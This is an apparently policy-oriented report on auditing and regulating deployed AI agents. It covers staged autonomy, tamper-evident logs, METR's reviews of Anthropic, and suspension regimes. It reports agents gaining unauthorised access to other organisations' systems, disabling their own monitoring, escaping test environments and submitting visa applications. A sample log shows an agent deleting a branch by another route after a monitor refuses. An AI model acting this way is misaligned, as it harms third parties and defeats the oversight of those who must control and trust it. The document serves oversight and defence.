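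How to handle unfinished work depends on what the agent has already done. If it has changed three of five routers, the operator can restore the saved settings, which Malik's system does automatically when a repair fails its checks. If it has charged a customer but not booked the delivery, someone can book the delivery or refund the charge. If it has sent a confidential file to a stranger, nobody can undo that. If a payment's confirmation may have been lost, a second attempt could pay twice, but giving each payment a unique identifier lets the bank recognise the repeat.

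The system also has to stay safe after the agent stops. The Simplex design, which engineers developed to control physical machines, pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler one they trust. A separate module allows the capable controller's next action only if the simple controller could keep the machine safe after any possible result. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, while it can still prevent harm.

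For a trading agent, the simple controller might be a short program that cancels open orders and makes the missing protective trades. Malik's network agents fall back to giving advice, and engineers make the repairs. *R* is harder to define for office work than for a machine with well-understood physics, so operators may have to approximate it with rules, such as never changing a database without a working backup. The fallback needs its own credentials, or revoking the agent's access could disable the fallback too. A regulator that suspended a whole product would also have to plan for unfinished work.

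### One agent from promotion to reinstatement

A hypothetical firm with 40 code repositories wants an agent to delete old branches. For four weeks the agent only records which branches it would delete, and the firm compares its choices with those of its programmers. The agent wrongly selects several branches that hold released versions of the software, so an engineer adds a rule to protect them. The agent then suggests deletions for a month, and programmers rarely need to correct them.

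Next, the agent deletes branches with approval. Reviewers examine 600 proposals and find no bad ones. They also catch 17 of 20 bad proposals that the firm has planted, so their recall is about 85%. Allowing for the bad proposals that reviewers miss, the upper bound on the agent's rate of bad proposals is about 0.6%. The firm lets the agent delete up to 20 branches a day without asking, but only in two test repositories and only if programmers have already merged the changes into the main code. It keeps a copy of each deleted branch for 30 days. At 20 deletions a day and a rate of 0.6%, the agent would make a mistake about every eight days, and a programmer could undo it in minutes. The permission lasts 60 days, or until the model changes.

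In the sixth week, an overnight build fails because it needed a branch that the agent had deleted. The agent and its model haven't changed, but a team has started using merged branches in its builds, which nobody did when the firm collected its evidence. Once a programmer confirms that the deletion caused the failure, the firm's software acts without waiting for a full explanation. It cancels the credentials of the agent and its two sub-agents, rejects 11 queued deletions, and returns the agent to making suggestions. The programmer restores the branch and finds that builds also use three of the 11 branches that were queued for deletion.

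An engineer adds a gate that checks whether any build uses a branch before the agent can delete it. The firm replays the incident, confirms the gate would have prevented it, and lets the agent delete branches with approval again. It doesn't count the 600 earlier reviews, because they came before the builds used merged branches. After 300 new reviews with no bad proposals, the upper bound on the rate of bad proposals is about 1.2%, twice what it was at the first promotion. The firm therefore lets the agent delete branches without approval again, but at half the original limit, ten deletions a day, for 30 days. In the other 38 repositories, every deletion still needs a person's approval.

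## Who checks the evidence, and can it be shared without exposing users?

In the branch-deletion example, the same firm gained from giving the agent more freedom, planted the bad proposals, counted the mistakes and decided how many to accept. Its own repositories were at risk, so it had good reason to count carefully. A company that sells an agent has more mixed motives, because customers want an agent that interrupts them less and many of the harms its monitor misses fall on other people.

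The company can make its agent look safer without falsifying anything, by making its monitor less sensitive. Its reviewers will then confirm fewer failures and customers will see fewer refusals, even though more harmful actions get through. If only the company has the logs, nobody else can discover this by running the old settings on the same actions.

Honest mistakes are probably more common, and they can last a long time when no outsider is checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, in its August 2026 Risk Report. The classifiers' error rates could not have revealed it, because they are measured only on traffic that reaches a classifier.

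Preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal gaps in a developer's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, mostly of cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an evaluation group.

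Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of them.

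### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of the Risk Reports in which Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause one by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about the model's use. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

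In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

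The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission was serious, since if the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, keeping it low will depend more on monitoring as models improve.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

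The terms of METR's access have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them.

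Deeper access has not made the evidence easier for the public to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where experts might well disagree.

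METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, shows why that judgement matters. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How a log can reveal tampering

An auditor who reads a company's log needs to know whether anyone has edited it, and can use hashes to check. Anyone can calculate an entry's hash, but nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same hash. The table shows a log with three entries and invented four-character hashes. Hashes from the widely used SHA-256 function have 64 characters.

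| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to delete the branch "billing-v2" | None | a31f |
| 2 | Monitor refuses, because the user did not name this branch | a31f | 7c08 |
| 3 | Agent deletes the branch by another route | 7c08 | e95b |

A logging service builds the chain as follows:

1. It calculates the hash of entry 1.
2. It adds that hash to entry 2 before hashing entry 2, and then does the same for entry 3.
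3. It signs each hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can create one.
4. It sends the latest signed hash to the auditor, who can't work out the log's contents from it.

If *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, each hash after the first is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

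so it depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose an engineer later changes entry 2 to "Monitor allows". Its hash changes from 7c08 to, say, 4d62, and no longer matches the hash stored in entry 3. The engineer could put 4d62 into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash. The chain would then be consistent, but the engineer couldn't sign the new hashes without the private key.

If the company's managers approve of the change and control the key, they can sign the altered chain. The auditor would still have the original hash, e95b, and the new chain would not end in it. The auditor's copy also makes it possible to detect the removal of entry 3, which the signatures alone would not reveal because the first two entries form a valid signed chain by themselves. However, the copy covers only entries made before the auditor received it. If the service sends a hash once a day, the company has up to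 a day to rewrite the newest entries.

Nian and colleagues grade a log 0 if it has no protection, 1 for append-only storage, 2 for a hash chain and 3 for digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had cryptographic protection or otherwise made tampering evident. Delay doesn't seem to be the reason so few did. They tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. It would typically add less than half a second to an agent's work over 50 calls, while a language model often takes one to 30 seconds to produce a single response.

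Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the rule of three, blocking all 48 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%, even for attacks of the same kinds. Nian and colleagues built Aegis themselves and have not yet used it for a complete audit of a deployed system. The timing result is still believable, because hashing and signing a short record takes very little computing.

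A tamper-evident log can reveal later changes to its entries, but not whether they were true when written or whether any are missing. If an agent records that a user approved an email when nobody did, the log preserves the false entry. To find false or missing entries, an auditor needs independent records, such as the mail gateway's log in Zhao's example.

### Keeping the agent away from its monitor

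In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A monitored system should not be able to change its monitor or log. An agent may need to send entries to the log, but a separate service should write and sign them, using credentials the agent can't access.

This is awkward for coding agents because a monitor's settings are often stored in the repositories the agents maintain. Changes to those files should require approval from someone outside the agent's task. The operator's software can also check before each session that the installed monitor's hash matches the approved version's.

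A monitor that has stopped working is easy to overlook because it produces no alarms. One remedy is to have it write a log entry every minute, even when nothing has happened. A missing entry shows that it has stopped, and the operator can block risky actions until it works again.

The separation should extend to staff, so that people whose targets depend on how widely customers use an agent can't change the monitor's threshold by themselves. If the signed log also records every threshold change, an auditor can tell whether a fall in alerts came from a safer agent or a less sensitive monitor.

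### Checking records without exposing users

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with European data protection law's principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. They list several possible remedies but don't establish which would leave enough detail for an audit. The table compares five approaches.

| Approach | What an auditor can verify | What is lost |
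|---|---|---|
| Summaries over many users | Broad patterns and trends | Individual cases and rare failures |
| Review inside the company's systems | Individual records, including ones the auditor chooses | Some users' privacy, and the public's ability to check the conclusions |
| Redaction | Timing, order and the remaining details | Any judgement that depends on a removed detail |
| Secure hardware | That an agreed program produced the reported result | The chance to investigate a surprising case |
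| Cryptographic proofs | That an exact statement about hidden records is true | Answers to questions that nobody specified in advance |

Anthropic's Clio produces aggregate summaries of many users' conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, describes each group and drops groups that contain too few users. Analysts can see, for example, that many people are using an agent for tax advice, without reading anyone's messages.

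Clio is much less suitable for measuring rare failures. If an agent does serious damage in one session out of 100,000, a million sessions will contain about ten cases. If those cases all look different, the minimum group size that protects individual users would hide every one of them. An outside auditor would also have to trust the model that wrote the summaries.

When auditors work inside the company's systems, they can read the original text but take away only their conclusions. This gives them the best chance of understanding an unusual case. But more people then read users' messages, so the company should log which records each auditor opens.

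Redaction can work with a signed log if the logging service hashes each field separately, together with a long random number. The company can then remove an email address but leave its hash, which lets an auditor confirm that the rest of the record is genuine. In a dispute, the company can reveal the address and the random number, and the auditor can check that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

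If the company removes an address from the evidence, it may remove what the auditor needs to know. The company could replace the address with a label such as "approved recipient", but then the auditor would have to trust the label. Removing names and addresses also may not protect the user, since an unusual request can identify the person who made it.

Secure hardware can run a program in a part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash, so an auditor who has inspected the program can confirm that this program ran and that nobody changed its result. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such chips. The company could also give the program only some of its logs, unless the program checks them against a signed hash that the auditor already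 holds.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A firm might use one to prove that every email in its signed log has a matching approval. The method suits fixed rules, which a program can check exactly. Proving that a large language model gave a particular verdict is possible in principle but generally takes far more computing than running the model. In either case, the proof would not show that the underlying log entries are accurate.

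These methods work better together. At the end of each day, a company could send its auditor a single signed hash covering the day's entries. The auditor would then choose 300 entries at random, and the company would open only those, inside its own systems. Since the auditor chooses after receiving the hash, the company can't pick favourable entries or edit unfavourable ones without being caught. If the company hashes each entry and combines the hashes in pairs, in a structure called a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only about 20 other hashes to check one entry among a million.

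On a day with a million entries, the auditor would read 300 of them, or 0.03%. If all 300 complied with the policy, the 95% upper bound on the share of the day's entries that didn't would be 1%. That may be low enough for a rule about keeping proper approvals, but not for catastrophic failures. To check for those, the auditor would also need to review flagged actions and plant test cases.

### The case for continuous access and the objections to it

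An auditor who reads a finished report depends on the evidence the company chose. With continuous access, the auditor can choose samples and see when someone changes a threshold or the company replaces a model. METR's earlier access was more limited. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, but the assessment covered only one month.

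Giving outside auditors deep access creates security risks because attackers could steal their accounts and auditors could leak what they learn. Requiring auditors to use company equipment reduces the risk, but may let the company see what they are investigating. Anthropic argues that it can't publish some safety evidence because criminals or competitors could use it. That is a good reason to have auditors, but a weaker one for letting the company alone decide what they must redact.

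Finding evaluators with the right skills may be the hardest of these problems to solve. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise in the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is discussing evaluation work with Anthropic. An evaluator who tests only a model can also miss the effect of the software around it, which matters a great deal for agents.

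Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more basic objection that companies seldom make standardised safety claims an auditor could verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine. The objection is weaker for narrow claims that an auditor can check against records, such as a claim that a person approved every external email.

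*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke METR's access at any time.

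The staffing point is hard to dispute. Six people spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged would need about 14 years, so they have to rely on samples, planted failures and automated tools, preferably ones that Anthropic didn't build. Gyges is also right that METR can't make Anthropic change a threshold or withdraw a model. But METR's reviews are still useful, because they have found an error in Anthropic's evidence and led to published, serious criticism of its risk assessment.

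Auditors should therefore state what kind of access they had, so that readers don't mistake a review of one document for a full investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. METR's October review relied on a report that Anthropic had written, so METR had little chance of detecting anything Anthropic had left out. Anthropic has said it aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would fund them and how to protect their independence.

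## Can a regulator tie permission to operate to live evidence?

METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but it can't make the company withdraw a model. A regulator may be able to, if the law lets it revoke the company's permission to operate. How closely its decisions follow live evidence depends on what evidence it receives, how quickly, who verifies that evidence and which permission the evidence can change. Two precedents from outside today's AI rules show how this can work. US federal agencies use continuous monitoring to review their computer systems' permission to operate, and California has suspended a company's driverless cars after a single crash.

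### Ongoing authorisation in US federal computing

Before a US federal agency runs a computer system, a senior official has to accept the security risk in writing. Agencies traditionally renewed this approval every three years. NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018) describes an alternative called ongoing authorisation, which has no fixed end date. The official keeps reviewing current evidence and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable. According to Tenable's *CA 6*, which reproduces federal guidance, a continuous monitoring programme can satisfy the three-year requirement, and the official must be a federal employee.

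After a system passes a full review, the agency monitors its security controls, such as limits on who can log in. Under SP 800-137, NIST's companion guide on continuous monitoring, the agency chooses how often to check each control. For example, it might scan for unpatched software every day but test its backup site once a year. The official reviews the results on a schedule, and sooner if the system changes significantly, a new threat appears or the monitoring finds unusually many weaknesses. If the risk has become unacceptable, the official can withdraw the authorisation, and the agency must then stop using the system.

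Automated tools can supply the evidence in close to real time, but a named person still makes the decision. Under NIST's guidance, failing to maintain effective monitoring can also be a reason to withdraw authorisation, so an agency can't keep its permission just because it has no bad results to show. Zabolotnii's contract treats an unknown gate the same way.

The precedent applies only partly to AI. It mainly concerns security controls, and an AI agent on a secure server can still delete the wrong records. The agency also owns the system and can read its logs directly, whereas an AI regulator would usually depend on a company for access to the system and its logs.

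### How California suspended Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

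Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October, citing both safety and misrepresentation. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV set no end date for the suspension but told the company how to apply for reinstatement.

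Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play it for regulators, but that connection problems had probably interrupted it in some meetings and staff had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

The suspension came 22 days after the crash, although Cruise had the decisive evidence almost immediately. Routine reporting would not have been much faster or more revealing, because California allowed ten days for collision reports and a written report can omit the dragging, as a shortened video can. The case also shows that a regulator can reasonably act without a precise failure rate, because one severe failure caused by software the whole fleet shared was strong evidence about the other cars.

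The DMV had already tried a smaller restriction. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The DMV's rewrite of its regulations, first published for comment in April 2025, includes more restrictions like this, such as limits on fleet size or on where cars may drive. It also requires more detailed data on events such as system failures and stuck cars.

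Since July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed police who see a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. These notices give the DMV evidence that originates with police rather than the company. Emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

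The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. The ability to delete a database doesn't by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

The Act spreads the monitoring of high-risk systems over several parties:

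- Providers must build systems that record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Deployers, the organisations using a system, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.
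- Providers must keep collecting and analysing data on performance after sale.
- Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

National authorities can ask for the logs and investigate. They can require a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and can restrict its sale if the provider doesn't act. Under these rules, the deployer would be the quickest to suspend a system, because it can see a problem before any report reaches an authority.

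Incident reports cover harm that has already happened. If a monitor blocks a dangerous action, the provider should learn from it through its own monitoring, but the near miss does not normally count as a serious incident. The authority might therefore have no reports about a system that has come close to causing serious harm many times.

These duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, so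 many older systems may supply no evidence even then.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, the one on providers' quality management. Without the others, providers and authorities have less guidance on what counts as adequate logging or monitoring.

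### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The postponement didn't affect the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests.

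A voluntary code of practice sets shorter deadlines for the first report of an incident, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. As of October, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

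The first serious test of these powers concerns agents that escaped from test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked other organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, partly to learn whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to people familiar with the matter.

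It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The people who spoke about the inquiry said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Even if the Act applies, restricting sales would put pressure on a developer but wouldn't directly stop it from running the same model in its own tests.

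The Commission's process has so far been much slower than California's. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Some of that delay is understandable, since its enforcement powers were only days old in early August and the legal question is new. But the Commission learned about the incidents after the fact and had to ask for details, rather than receiving live evidence.

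### The voluntary US commitments

The United States has taken a different route for the most capable models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees the work and makes sure problems are fixed.

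The accord had no dates at first. In December, the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those controls into force, and try to have independent board members review its compliance |

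All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could also start a month before a company has the minimum standards to audit against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question matters when each company hires its own auditor.

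Faster evidence may come from the administration's AI task force, which plans a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has told companies that it will not tolerate late notification. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, in October, so the government would receive a warning without gaining any new power to suspend a model.

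### The regimes compared

| Regime | What evidence arrives? | How quickly? | Who verifies it? | What permission can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal ongoing authorisation | Scans, tests of security controls, reports of changes | From near real time to yearly, depending on the control | The agency's assessors and authorising official | Whether the agency may run the system |
| California's driverless permits | Collision reports, video, police notices | Ten days for collisions in 2023; 72 hours for police notices since July 2026 | The DMV, sometimes using other agencies' evidence | Whether a company may test or run driverless cars |
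| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Incident reports, and logs on request | Two to 15 days for serious incidents | National authorities | Whether a system may stay on the market |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Incident reports, replies to requests, the Commission's own evaluations | Days for incidents under the voluntary code; months for the first inquiries | The Commission's AI Office | Whether a model may stay on the EU market |
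| US accord | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors | No deadline for finishing an audit | An auditor hired by the company, and its board committee | None by law |

Only the federal system depends on continuous evidence, and that evidence mostly concerns defences against attack. The regimes for cars and AI models rely mainly on reports made after something has gone wrong. Whenever a permission can change, a person or an authority makes the decision.

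### Should bad evidence suspend a system automatically?

A law could remove that step by requiring an agent's operator to send a regulator a signed record of confirmed failures, and by making the agent's permission lapse as soon as the evidence crossed a threshold. The main advantage would be speed. An agent that makes 12 tool calls a minute would make about 380,000 in the 22 days between Cruise's crash and its suspension. An automatic rule would also make it harder for a large company to talk a regulator out of acting.

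False alarms are a serious problem even when the statistical test is sound. Suppose a regulator supervises 200 systems that all meet the required standard, and tests each one continuously with at most a 5% chance of ever wrongly rejecting it. On average, up to ten would eventually lose their permission by mistake. With a sequential test like Wald's, raising the evidence threshold from 20 to 1,000 would reduce that to at most 0.2, but the test would need about 2.3 times as much data to catch an unsafe system. These figures assume that the monitor records failures correctly. If many companies used the same monitor, one bad update to it could get them all suspended on the same day.

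A company needs a chance to challenge the evidence, because the monitor may have wrongly flagged an authorised action or a rival may have provoked failures on purpose. EU law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority restricts its product, except in urgent cases. California suspended Cruise's permits first and left the company to seek reinstatement. Suspending first is easier to justify when the possible harm is irreversible, provided the suspension is narrow and someone reviews it within days.

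Suspending a system can harm people who depend on it. A 5% chance that the system is unsafe justifies suspension if leaving an unsafe system running would do at least 19 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. If a hospital has no substitute for the system, the two harms might be equal, and the regulator should then be at least 50% sure that the system is unsafe before suspending it. Requiring the hospital to keep a tested fallback would reduce the harm of stopping the system, making it reasonable to suspend on weaker evidence.

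General-purpose models raise this problem on a larger scale, because thousands of businesses may use the same one. Withdrawing the whole model because some agents deleted databases would also stop people from using it to translate letters. A regulator could instead suspend unsupervised deletions, or stop the developer from adding customers. Operators would still have to cut off the agents' credentials and deal with unfinished work under either order.

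Automatic suspension also gives companies a reason to hide failures. Let *S* be the cost of a suspension, *F* the fine for concealment and *d* the chance that the regulator discovers it. Reporting costs the company *S*, and concealment costs it *d*(*S* + *F*) on average. A company that cares only about money will therefore report if

*F* > *S*(1 − *d*)/*d*

If a suspension costs a company $10 million and a concealed incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the additional fine for concealment has to exceed $40 million to deter it. If the chance is 80%, a fine just over $2.5 million is enough. Independent evidence that makes discovery more likely can therefore deter concealment as well as a very large fine. The DMV learned about the dragging only because another agency knew of it.

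Regulators can also encourage honesty by reducing what a company loses when it reports a problem. If prompt reporting halved the cost of the suspension, the necessary fine in the first example would fall from $40 million to $15 million. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't fine pilots or suspend their certificates for accidental violations that they report to a NASA-run programme within ten days, although it makes exceptions for crimes and accidents.

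Automatic action seems justified only where the trigger is simple and the restriction is small. If an agent's monitor stops sending evidence, the agent could lose permission to take irreversible actions without approval until the evidence resumes. A confirmed severe failure could suspend the same kind of action across all copies of the agent, with a review within a few days. A rising failure rate should lead to tighter limits and an investigation, because the cause might be harder tasks or a change to the monitor. An accountable official should still decide whether to withdraw a whole product, after a hearing unless the danger is urgent.

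Even this modest scheme would need an agreed definition of a confirmed failure and a standard way to count such failures. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage. Until those methods mature, it is safer for a regulator to require a company to keep its monitor running and preserve its logs than to make its licence depend on a particular failure rate.
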